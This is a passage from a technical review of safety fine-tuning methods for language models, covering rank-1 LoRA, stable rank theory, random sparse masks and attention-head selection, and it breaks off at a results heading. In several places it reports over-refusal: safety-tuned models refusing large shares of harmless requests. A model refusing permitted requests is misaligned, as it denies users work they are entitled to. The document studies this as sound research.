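The up projection may be the best place because of how the MLP is structured, but this is an open question. A rank-1 correction to the up projection measures one feature of the token's vector and adds a fixed pattern across the neurons in proportion to it. The frozen gate projection then scales the result, so neurons whose gates are nearly shut hardly change. A correction to the down projection comes after the gates and is not limited in this way. In ordinary fine-tuning, however, Zhang and colleagues got their best results from a single down projection near the start of a Llama model, so the up projection's advantage may not extend beyond refusal training.

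The finding about rank also depends on the data. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same one-sentence thought followed by a refusal, and such uniform behaviour probably doesn't need many independent directions. Richer tasks can favour higher ranks. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* found that larger LoRA ranks generally gave GPT-2 a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics, code and general instructions. The fixed α = 16 may also have worsened the results at higher ranks, since Shuttleworth and colleagues saw more forgetting at high rank when α stayed fixed than when it grew with the rank.

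### Transplanting refusal from one model to another

Some independent evidence favors the MLP and the middle of the network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) moved some of the weights of RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, into the original model. They then counted refusals on sets of 30 harmful requests that the safe model refuses and the original answers.

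Moving all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three such sets, compared with 5, 2 and 10 when all the attention weights were moved. A Llama pair showed the same ordering. The comparison somewhat favours the MLP, because this Qwen model has about seven times as many weights in its MLP blocks as in its attention blocks.

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that raised refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. These models have 28 and 32 layers, so the same relative depth in a 48-layer model would be roughly layers 12 to 21, most of which fall in the "early" group that did worse in the LoRA comparison. In both studies, refusal did not depend mainly on the last layers, but the layers that worked best were at different relative depths.

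The transplant also transferred over-refusal. With the MLP weights of RealSafe-R1-7B, which carried most of the useful refusals, the original model refused 11 of 30 harmless requests. With the attention weights, it refused none.

### Stable rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman turned to LoRA after examining what full fine-tuning had done to the 14B model. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measured the *stable rank* of the difference. With σ₁ as the largest singular value, the stable rank of a matrix is

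(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Ordinary rank counts every direction in which a matrix acts, however weakly, while stable rank gives little weight to the weak directions. A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of (16 + 4 + 4 + 1)/16, or about 1.6. If all four values were equal, the stable rank would be 4. A rank-1 LoRA update always has a stable rank of 1.

In most layers the full update had a stable rank between about 40 and 100, so its strongest direction accounted for only 1 to 2.5% of its squared size. For comparison, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reports an average stable rank of 66 for the weights of GPT-2 after ordinary pretraining with AdamW, the usual optimizer.

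Earlier research suggested that one direction, or a few, inside a model largely controls refusal. If so, most of the 40 to 100 directions are unnecessary for safety, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that the unnecessary ones disturb reasoning. Zong and colleagues describe a disagreement over how many directions control refusal between Arditi and colleagues, who found a single refusal direction in each model they studied, and Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of them.

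The conjecture also lacks evidence that spreading the update over many directions does harm, since a high stable rank shows only that the update is spread out. Random variation between training batches scatters small changes over many directions too, and these might do little harm to reasoning. A direct test would keep only the strongest direction of the full update and check whether the model stays safe and recovers its reasoning.

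### The theory

The theory replaces the language model with linear regression. The model is a matrix W that maps an input vector x to the output xᵀW. It has a base task, which stands for reasoning, and then trains on a second task, which stands for safety. In each task, the input is a signal z plus noise ξ. The signal lies in a certain subspace of the input space and has variance s² in each direction there. The noise lies in all the remaining directions and has variance ε². The correct output is zᵀΘ, where Θ is the matrix the model ought to learn. The average squared error is then

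L(W) = s² ‖P(W − Θ)‖² + ε² ‖P⊥W‖²

P keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal, P⊥ keeps the part that acts on the noise, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term penalises wrong outputs for the signal, and the second penalises any response to the noise.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume the following:

- Training starts from Θ_base, so the model is already perfect at the base task.
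- The signals of the two tasks lie in perpendicular subspaces.
- In both tasks s²‖Θ‖² has the same value, C. This is the error of a model that always outputs zero, so a loss of C means that the ability is gone.
- The noise is vanishingly small compared with the signal.
- Learning even the weakest part of the safety task reduces the error more than removing the response to noise along the strongest base direction.

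They also need a measure of how many directions a task uses. This measure, the *intrinsic dimension*, is d = ‖Θ‖² / σ₁(Θ)². It applies the stable rank formula to what the task requires instead of to what training changed.

The first theorem covers full fine-tuning, which ends at Θ_safe:

L_safe = 0 and L_base ≥ C

The model learns safety perfectly and loses the base task completely, because the safety inputs contain faint noise along the directions the base task uses. The correct output for this noise is zero, so any remaining base ability adds a little error on the safety data, and training to the end removes all of that ability.

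The second theorem gives the cost of too low a rank. For LoRA of rank r,

L_safe ≥ C (1 − r / d_safe)

whenever r is smaller than d_safe. Rank 1 on a safety task of intrinsic dimension 4 leaves at least three quarters of C unlearned.

In the third theorem, the rank is at least as high as the safety task needs. Call the needed rank R. The difference r − R is the *overshoot*, and apart from terms that vanish with the noise,

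L_safe ≈ 0 and L_base ≤ C × (r − R) / d_base

LoRA uses R directions to learn safety. Each spare direction can cancel one singular component of the base task, starting with the strongest, because removing that one reduces the response to noise the most. If the base task's ability is spread over many components, losing a few matters little.

Suppose safety needs rank 1. Rank 4 then has an overshoot of 3, and rank 16 has an overshoot of 15.

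| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Share of C in its strongest direction | Largest loss at overshoot 3 | Largest loss at overshoot 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% of C | 12.7% of C |
| 15.5 | 6.5% | 19.4% of C | 96.8% of C |
| 1.2 | 83.3% | no useful bound | no useful bound |

In the last row, the formula gives a loss of 250% of C for an overshoot of 3. The bound is uninformative here because the loss can't exceed 100%. The damage could still be severe, since a single spare direction would remove 83% of C. The theory thus predicts that LoRA works best when safety is low-dimensional and the ability being preserved is high-dimensional, and that an exact match in rank would leave that ability almost intact.

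### How well the theory fits real models

Assuming that the signals are perpendicular removes much of the original problem. A request for instructions to synthesize a poison and a GPQA chemistry question share vocabulary and concepts, but the model has to refuse the first and answer the second. With such overlap, even the smallest update that teaches refusal may affect the harmless question. The refusals on the coding tests suggest that this overlap occurs in practice.

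The theorems also leave out training time. They describe the end of unlimited training, but the paper's appendix gives a formula for each step of gradient descent. At each step, the remaining distance to the end point is multiplied by 1 − 2ηs² in the safety directions and by 1 − 2ηε² in the others, where η is the step size. With s² = 1 in both tasks, ε² = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the error on each task is about 0.1% of C after 50 steps of full fine-tuning. The model has learned safety and kept 99% of its base weights, and it would need about 3,500 steps to lose half of them. Under the theory's assumptions, full fine-tuning can therefore also avoid the tax if it is stopped early.

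Nobody has measured the intrinsic dimension of reasoning here. Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer from LoRA's success that it is high, but *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* complicates that inference. It trained a rank-1 adapter on every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using R1's written reasoning as examples.

This 2025 paper reports that the correction recovered 73 to 90% of what full fine-tuning gained on three reasoning benchmarks. The success of rank 1 is weak evidence that safety is low-dimensional, and this result is likewise weak evidence that reasoning training is nearly low-dimensional, because the change that brings out an ability can be much simpler than the ability itself.

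### Models without reasoning training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the prediction that LoRA should preserve instruction following less well than reasoning, because instruction following should have a lower intrinsic dimension. When they safety-trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, LoRA did fail to give a good trade-off. But that model is also much smaller than the three reasoning models, so its size could have caused the failure.

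Larger chat models gave the opposite result. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three of them on 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, each paired with a safe answer. They tested the models on other attacks, including those in a collection called WildJailbreak. All scores are percentages:

| Model | Safety training | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH500 |
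|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

The Llama rows are the best evidence for LoRA, because the two methods reached almost the same safety and only full fine-tuning damaged mathematics. In the other two models, 7 or 8% of attacks still succeeded after LoRA, so part of its advantage may come from achieving less safety than full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues also read the fully fine-tuned models' answers and found that they often refused harmless requests, which would explain MMLU scores far below chance.

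LoRA's update was larger than that of full fine-tuning in most layers, so a small update does not explain how LoRA preserved these models. But LoRA shifted the models' internal vectors less on harmless inputs and more on jailbreaks. Rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks weakened the gain in safety, and very low ranks reduced general ability somewhat more. The overshoot theory predicts the opposite, with poor safety at low rank and lost ability at high rank.

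These runs also partly fill a gap in the rank-1 experiment. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, arguing that these need further defences, such as input filters. LoRA can evidently teach resistance to jailbreaks when the training data contain them. It is unknown whether a rank-1 correction trained on plain harmful requests resists any jailbreaks.

### Tests on reasoning models in 2026

The nearest thing to a replication is the DirectRefusal baseline that Lee and colleagues ran on DeepSeek's distilled models, two of which are the same as in the rank-1 experiment. They describe LoRA of rank 32 on the query and value matrices for all their runs, though they also say that baselines kept their original settings. In this table, each cell gives the percentage before and after training:

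| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 82.1 → 82.8 | 0.0 → 8.4 | 53.8 → 52.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 63.6 → 33.6 | 1.2 → 43.6 | 69.2 → 67.6 |
| Llama-8B | 54.0 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 50.0 | 67.7 → 62.9 |

Only the 8B model became reliably safe on StrongREJECT, and it lost the most reasoning ability. It also began to refuse half of the harmless XSTest requests. These results do not refute the rank-1 result, because these runs used attention-only LoRA, which tends to learn less, and a learning rate one-fifth as high. But the rank-1 models may over-refuse just as badly.

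Results with other safety data conflict. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) used LoRA to train four reasoning models on SafeChain, including R1 distillations with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 fell by about 20%, even though the training data included reasoning examples. When Lee and colleagues trained on SafeChain, the 7B model lost nothing and the 8B model lost less than four points. Using LoRA therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps its reasoning ability.

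Studies outside safety point to the same conclusion. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) used LoRA and full fine-tuning to each teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to 168 MMLU questions it had got wrong. The model forgot the answers to 188 other questions with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions it forgot slightly more with LoRA, 286 against 264. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) is more favourable to LoRA, which caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, but it compared LoRA only with other methods that restrict training or reduce the resources it needs. In one of the three exceptions, LoRA caused the most forgetting after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate.

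### The missing comparisons

The main doubt about the original experiment also concerns the learning rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, although LoRA usually works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. The rate may therefore have been too high for full fine-tuning.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, show why that could matter. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at several learning rates and found that, at equal training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability. As a step gets larger, its benefit to the loss grows more and more slowly, but it rotates the model's internal vectors in proportion to its size. A few large steps therefore disturb the model more than many small ones that reach the same loss. Full fine-tuning at a learning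 rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ might have matched LoRA's safety with much less damage.

LoRA had ten saved models to form its frontier from, while full fine-tuning had five, so LoRA had more chances of a lucky score, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems. But LoRA kept its reasoning through twice as many passes, so its advantage did not come from shorter training.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not include a random control either. The three groups of layers they compared had equal numbers of trained weights, which makes it likely that location matters, but they chose all three groups by hand. A rank-1 LoRA also differs from full fine-tuning in two ways, because it trains far fewer numbers and confines each matrix to one direction of change. Training 2.7 million weights scattered at random through the same MLP matrices would separate these two differences. That update would train equally few numbers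 but have a far higher rank, so if it preserved reasoning equally well, low rank could not be the explanation.

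## Training a random subset of weights

Researchers first trained random subsets of weights to save memory, and most of their experiments measure only how well a model learns a new task. The results are still relevant to the safety tax because, if almost any small set of weights can learn a new behaviour, success with a carefully chosen set is weak evidence that the choice mattered.

### Sparse Random Parameter Adaptation

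Rios, Dognin and colleagues at IBM introduced Sparse Random Parameter Adaptation (SpaRTA) in *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025). The method picks the trainable weights at random before training starts and keeps that selection fixed. Every weight has the same small chance of being picked, except those in the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), which all stay frozen. With a chance of 0.05%, a model with 7 billion weights has about 3.5 million trainable ones, spread across every layer.

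SpaRTA does not store a mask of 7 billion zeros and ones. For each trainable weight it keeps two 16-bit integers, which give the row and column, and a 16-bit number for the change, which starts at zero. A training step then runs as follows:

1. Add the stored changes to the chosen weights.
2. Run a batch of examples through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient for the stored changes only.
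4. Subtract the changes again, which restores the original weights.
5. Update the stored changes with the optimizer Adam.

Training with Adam requires four numbers for every trainable weight: its value, its gradient and two running averages. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model therefore takes 56 gigabytes for these alone. SpaRTA takes 14.8 gigabytes when it trains 1% of the weights, and 14 of those hold the model. SpaRTA must also store the row and column number of each weight it trains, so it saves memory only if it trains less than half of the model.

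Rios and colleagues tested SpaRTA on eight classification tasks. One was telling positive from negative film reviews from IMDB, and the other seven came from GLUE, a set of short language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma with 2 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They replaced each model's output layer with a small classifier, which they trained in full. The smallest masks selected 0.037% of Gemma's weights and 0.048% of Mistral's, matching the size of a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices.

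On IMDB, every SpaRTA and LoRA run came within 0.6 points of full fine-tuning. That means little, since training the classifier alone already gave 93 to 96% accuracy. GLUE separates the methods better. These are averages over its seven tasks:

| Method | Gemma, base | Gemma, instruction-tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 84.4 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
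| SpaRTA, 5% | 85.6 | 83.5 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| SpaRTA, 0.5% | 83.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| SpaRTA, same size as LoRA | 74.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Classifier only | 66.2 | 56.2 | 75.3 | 84.2 |

In three of the four models, training a random subset of weights worked about as well as LoRA with the same number of trainable weights. In base Gemma, it scored more than eight points lower. That model's test loss on RTE, a GLUE task with only about 2,200 training examples, was 0.69, the same as giving each of the two answers a 50% chance, so it had learned essentially nothing.

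Rios and colleagues conclude that the number of independent trained parameters matters more than their arrangement. They also compared the published base and instruction-tuned versions of both models and found that nearly all the differences between the matrices had full or nearly full rank. A full-rank change can still have a low stable rank, so this is weaker evidence against the low-rank hypothesis than it looks.

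The experiments measured only performance on the new tasks. Replacing the models' output layers left them unable to generate text, so nobody could check how fine-tuning had affected their reasoning.

### Why random weights can be enough

A thousand training examples put a few thousand conditions on a model's answers, and a model with billions of weights can meet them in many different ways. If a random subset of the weights is large enough, some of these solutions change only weights in that subset.

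Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested how few weights could be trained before performance fell. They trained random weights in the query and value matrices of OPT, an older family of language models, using 1,000 examples for each of 11 tasks. In the 13-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning averaged 75.8 and LoRA 75.9. Training a random 0.01% of the weights averaged 76.1, and training a random 0.001%, about 130,000 weights, averaged 75.2. In the smallest OPT model, with 125 million weights, the average fell from 62.4 with full fine-tuning to 57.0 with 0.001%, or about 1,250 weights.

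More training data also calls for more trainable weights. On a reading task with 27,300 examples, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 when training a random 0.1% of its weights, and 74.5 when training 0.01%. Xu and Zhang present random masking as a way to show how much spare capacity a pretrained model has, and they warn that harder tasks may use it up.

A theory from Meta tries to explain why training a random subset of weights can work. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) divided the matrices of RoBERTa-base into blocks of rows or columns and found that the blocks' singular values were almost indistinguishable in overall strength and in how quickly they fell off. The theory combines this similarity with the claim that a few directions in a pretrained model's internal vectors already carry most of what a new task needs. A wide enough block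 must overlap those directions, so its gradient is not zero and a small step within the block lowers the loss.

The theorem guarantees that training any such block can make some progress, but not that all blocks do equally well. Evidence also suggests that the arrangement of the trained weights matters. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns instead of scattered weights, scores were lower and fell faster as fewer weights were trained. Kowsher and colleagues get good results with single rows or columns, but their method switches to a new row or column every 500 steps, so a full run trains several.

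Individual weights are not interchangeable at the start of fine-tuning. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, found that 1% of the weights in a RoBERTa-large matrix accounted for 99% of the size of its gradient. A random mask misses nearly all of these weights. Training only the weights it selects can still reach a solution, but those weights have to move much further.

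### Why the learning rate has to rise

When fewer weights are trainable, each has to move further to produce the same change in output. Suppose a task requires one output to rise by 1, and each of d weights raises that output by exactly as much as the weight itself rises. Full fine-tuning can achieve this by raising every weight by 1/d. If only a fraction p of the weights can change, each has to rise by 1/(pd). The total distance moved, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, grows from 1/√d to 1/√(pd). With p = 0.01%, each trainable weight moves 10,000 times as far as it would in full fine-tuning, and the total distance is 100 times as long.

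Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient, so the rate has to grow about as fast as the mask shrinks for training to finish in the same number of steps. Xu and Zhang found this pattern in Llama-2-7B on a sentiment task. The best rate was 10⁻⁴ with 1% of the weights, 10⁻³ with 0.1% and 10⁻² with 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at about 95.5% at all three. In OPT, training 0.001% of the weights often worked best at a rate of 10⁻¹, at which full fine-tuning and LoRA quickly diverged.

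A mask keeps training stable at such high learning rates by flattening the loss. Plain gradient descent is stable when the learning rate is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss. Xu and Zhang prove that, in linear regression, a random mask shrinks λ roughly in proportion to p, so the highest stable rate grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. They also measured this flattening in OPT.

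Too low a learning rate may explain SpaRTA's failure on base Gemma. For GLUE, Rios and colleagues tried rates only up to 10⁻³. In most of Xu and Zhang's runs, that was the best rate for a 0.1% mask, while a 0.01% mask needed 10⁻². The 0.037% mask lies between the two, so its best rate may have been above 10⁻³. The model also did worst on the tasks with the fewest training examples, and so the fewest training steps, as would be expected if the rate was too low.

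Freezing 99.99% of a model does not in itself protect its old abilities, because the longer distance can change them more. Suppose a second output depends on the same d weights, but with random signs, so that the new task neither helps nor harms it on average. Its accidental change is proportional to the total distance, so it is 100 times as large under the 0.01% mask as under the evenly spread update. Both changes are tiny when d is in the billions, and real full fine-tuning also adds a lot of noise that a mask would block.

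### What freezing a random half preserves

The most direct evidence on preservation comes from training a much larger random subset. *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), short for half fine-tuning, freezes a random half of every layer and trains the rest. It selects whole matrices, two of the four in each attention block and one or two of the three in each MLP block.

Two Llama-2 models were trained on Tülu V2, a broad collection of instructions with answers. The general average covers six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The factual recall score is the average over three sets of trivia and similar questions, which the models answer from memory.

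| Model | Training | General average | GSM8K | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 34.4 | 12.0 | 22.9 |
| | full fine-tuning | 41.0 | 25.0 | 14.7 |
| | random half | 42.9 | 30.5 | 18.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | none | 45.0 | 34.5 | 15.7 |
| | full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 45.0 | 4.9 |
| | random half | 50.1 | 46.5 | 7.8 |

Training a random half of the weights preserved more factual recall than full fine-tuning in both models. It also gave a higher general average, so the better recall was not simply a result of learning less. On one general benchmark, HumanEval, the 7B model scored lower, at 34.6 compared with 36.9 after full fine-tuning. After subsequent DPO, the two methods had nearly the same general average, and training the random half again preserved slightly more recall.

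The recall scores may partly measure the form of the answers, because they count only exact matches. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences would lose points even if it knew the answer. The untrained 13B model also scored lower than the 7B one, which is hard to explain by knowledge alone. Nor do the results show that the method preserves reasoning, because GSM8K scores rose in every run. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might also have had the same effect as freezing half the weights, as it did in the comparison with LoRA in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*.

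Hui and colleagues also trained Llama-2-chat-7B on eight tasks in sequence, drawing a new half of the weights to train for each. This method scored 51.3 overall and lost 5.6% on earlier tasks, while full fine-tuning scored 45.7 and lost 10.2%. LoRA scored 6.4 and lost 45.2%, an extreme case of the forgetting that Shuttleworth and colleagues saw in their six-task sequence.

The method of choosing which half of the weights to train made a large difference. Picking half of the matrices from the model as a whole scored 46.9, training every other layer scored 47.9, and balancing the choice within each layer scored 51.3. All three methods train about half of the weights and choose them without using the data.

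### Random against chosen weights

In 2024, two groups compared random masks with masks based on the gradient. Song and colleagues' method, SIFT, trains only the weights with the largest gradients on the first batch of training data. They compared it with random selection in RoBERTa-large on RTE and on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each method trained about 800,000 weights, all in the attention blocks.

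SIFT scored higher than random selection with all five combinations of attention matrices tested, by about 1.5 to 2.2 points on the average of the two tasks. With all four attention matrices, SIFT scored 85.9 on RTE and random selection scored 83.8, a difference of about six of the 277 questions in RTE's evaluation set. On MRPC, the gap was much larger when fewer weights were trained.

Song and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign of redundancy. SIFT's real advantage may be even smaller, because they report no separate learning rate for the random runs. Both methods trained about 0.2% of the model, and at that fraction Xu and Zhang's random masks usually needed a learning rate well above SIFT's 7 × 10⁻⁵.

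Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Performance with Gradient-Based Parameter Selection*, chose weights afresh at every step. Their method, Gradient-Mask Tuning, computes the gradient for all weights, discards the smallest 10 to 40% of its entries, and updates the remaining weights. A weight that stays still at one step may move at the next, so the finished model need not have any unchanged weights. The random control discards the same share of updates by lot. Each score below is an average over the benchmarks for that kind of task:

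| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | Random updates | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 51.2 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 53.7 | 55.8 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 58.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, code | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, general instructions | 41.0 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, general instructions | 47.2 | 50.2 | 50.5 |

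The gradient mask scored higher than random updates in all six cases, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. Random updates beat full fine-tuning in four of the six, so part of the gain comes from making fewer updates, whichever ones they are. Half fine-tuning, another random scheme in the paper, scored 51.4 on mathematics with Llama-3-8B, 4.4 points below random updates. That difference is larger than any between random updates and the gradient mask. The two random schemes differ in how much of the model they train as well as in how they choose which parts to train.

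Li and colleagues also report a finding that seems to contradict the success of random masks. They took a Mistral model after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and reset some of its weights to their original values. When they chose the weights at random, scores clearly fell once 40% or more were reset. When they reset the weights that had changed least, scores held up until about 80% were reset. Resetting the weights that had changed most quickly ruined the model.

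This experiment removes changes after training, so the remaining weights can't adjust to compensate, as they can when a model trains under a mask from the start. Even for resets, 40% is not a general threshold. Hui and colleagues reset a random half of the matrices in their fine-tuned models, and the general average fell by 0.6 points in the 7B model and rose by 2.0 in the 13B one. DARE, an earlier method, discards 90% or more of the changes at random with little loss, but it scales up the ones it keeps to compensate.

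More recently, *GEM* (Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) still reported better accuracy with an informed mask than with a random mask or a mask of the largest gradients when training 0.1% of the weights. Its method divides each weight's gradient by the weight itself and favours weights with a high ratio, on the view that a given change matters more to a small weight. It also selects more weights from layers where the ratios are large and evenly spread.

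The random and largest-gradient masks train the same number of weights in every layer. *GEM*, however, changes both how many weights each layer gets and which ones are picked within it. Changing the number per layer alone raised accuracy on a sentiment task from 91.7 to 94.8%, so *GEM* could beat the random mask without picking better weights within a layer.

*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) describes another study in which a random mask beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning, and a mask based on an earlier full fine-tuning run did better still. In Sehanobish and Lovering's 2026 test, the gap between random and chosen entries was close to zero in SFT but very large in reinforcement learning. These comparisons suggest that an informed choice of weights usually helps a model learn, but that in SFT the benefit is often only a point or two when the budget of trainable weights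 is large.

### What a fair random control requires

The differences between informed and random masks are small enough for flaws in the comparison to produce them. A fair random control, including those in safety experiments on attention heads and refusal neurons, has to meet four conditions:

1. **Equal budget.** Both runs train the same number of weights, since very small masks can fail for lack of capacity.
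2. **Equal spread.** The random weights lie in the same layers and the same kinds of matrix, in the same numbers. Otherwise the comparison tests the choice of layer as well as the choice of weights.
3. **Its own learning rate.** The experimenter searches for the best rate for the random mask separately, over a range that reaches high enough.
4. **Several seeds.** The random run is repeated with newly drawn masks. On a small inference task called CB, Xu and Zhang's scores for the 13-billion-weight model ranged from 76.2 to 89.3 across mask sizes with no trend, although each was already an average of three runs.

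None of these comparisons between random and informed masks clearly meets all four conditions. Song and colleagues match the budget and the kinds of matrix, but they don't report separate learning rates or repeated runs. Li and colleagues match the share of updates, but their gradient mask can favour some layers, and they don't report separate learning rates or repeated runs either. Kang and colleagues match the budget and the spread of weights between random and largest-gradient masks, but not between random masks and GEM. They used three seeds in a small test on OPT-125M.

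Xu and Zhang tested random masks most carefully, searching separately for the learning rate and running each setting three times, but they did not compare the random masks with a gradient-based one. Rios and colleagues also searched for learning rates but did not test an informed mask. Hui and colleagues measured old knowledge as well as new skills, but they compared random halves only with full fine-tuning and with one another. It is therefore still unknown whether a well-chosen mask preserves more than an equally well-tuned random one.

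## Choosing attention heads by conflict between safety and ability

A random mask is hard to beat when the only aim is to learn a new task. An informed choice could help more in safety training, which also has to preserve the model's existing abilities, because some weights may matter for refusals and hardly at all for mathematics. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for such weights among the attention heads. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), scores every head before training, trains the quarter with the lowest scores and freezes the rest of the model. For comparison, they also trained a random quarter of the heads, and they measured mathematics and general knowledge after training. They also tested CAST with gradient projection, which corrects the update itself, but the results below come from plain SFT.

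### The conflict score

The score needs two small sets of examples. Cai and colleagues used 500 MMLU questions to represent general ability and 500 plainly worded harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, to represent safety. They then treated each head as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the safety loss and the gradient of the MMLU loss for the head's weights, and take the cosine of the angle between them.
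2. Turn the cosine into a conflict value, O = (1 − cos) / 2. This is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposed.
3. Switch the head off and record how much MMLU accuracy changes and how much the refusal rate changes.
4. Rank all heads by each of these changes and express each rank as a number between 0 and 1. Call them R_util and R_safe.
5. Compute the sensitivity, S = exp(R_util − R_safe), and multiply the two parts to get the score, C = O × S.

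A head scores high if its gradients conflict and the model needs it more for general ability than for safety. Here are three made-up heads:

| Cosine | O | R_util | R_safe | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 1.61 |
| −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 0.81 |

The first two heads have equally opposed gradients, but the first scores four times as high because switching it off affects MMLU more than refusals. The third head's gradients agree, so a small safety step should slightly help general ability. This head still scores twice as high as the second, whose gradients clearly conflict. "Conflict score" is therefore a little misleading as a name, because S can outweigh the direction of the gradients.

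The cosine also ignores the size of the gradients. The harm that a small safety step does to ability depends on the dot product of the two gradients, which equals the cosine times both their lengths. With a cosine of −0.6 and two gradients of length 0.1, the dot product is −0.006. With a cosine of −0.1 and two gradients of length 1, it is −0.1, which is about 17 times as harmful. Cai and colleagues use S to measure a head's importance, but S is based on removing the whole head, and fine-tuning changes a head much less than that. Steps 3 and 4 also use the absolute size of each change, so a head whose removal improves MMLU accuracy counts as much as one whose removal lowers it by the same amount.

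The published averages are hard to reconcile with the formula. If both ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, S can't average more than about 1.18 over all heads. Cai and colleagues report an overall average of 1.7 for Llama, with averages of 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13 for the four quarters of its heads, sorted by S. The exponential of a single evenly spread rank would have almost the same quarter averages (2.41, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14). Either a great many heads tied at the bottom of the safety ranking, or the experiments used a different score from the printed one.

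### Training one quarter of the heads

For each of three chat models, Cai and colleagues sorted the attention heads by C and divided them into four equal buckets. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 1,024 heads each, so a bucket holds 256. Qwen2.5-7B has 784, so a bucket holds 196. In each run they trained only the heads in one bucket, using the same data, learning rate and number of steps.

The training set had 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, split equally among plain harmful requests, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The model saw each example once. The random control used a quarter of the heads, chosen uniformly at random. Every reported score is an average over three seeds.

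Training changed only the query matrices and left the key, value and output matrices frozen. Each head has its own rows in the query matrix, which makes it easier to attribute an effect to a single head.

The baseline that Cai and colleagues call "Full SFT" trains only a rank-32 LoRA on the query matrices of all heads. In Llama, this comes to about 8.4 million trained parameters, or 0.1% of the model. The experiment therefore compares one restricted update with narrower ones and can't show how CAST compares with changing every weight.

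LoRA also does not fully separate the heads. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* that standard LoRA uses one matrix A for all the heads in a layer. Only the rows of B belong to particular heads. Selecting a quarter of the heads cuts the trained rows of B to a quarter but does not by itself reduce A, so the number of trained values would fall by much less than three quarters.

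### Results in three models

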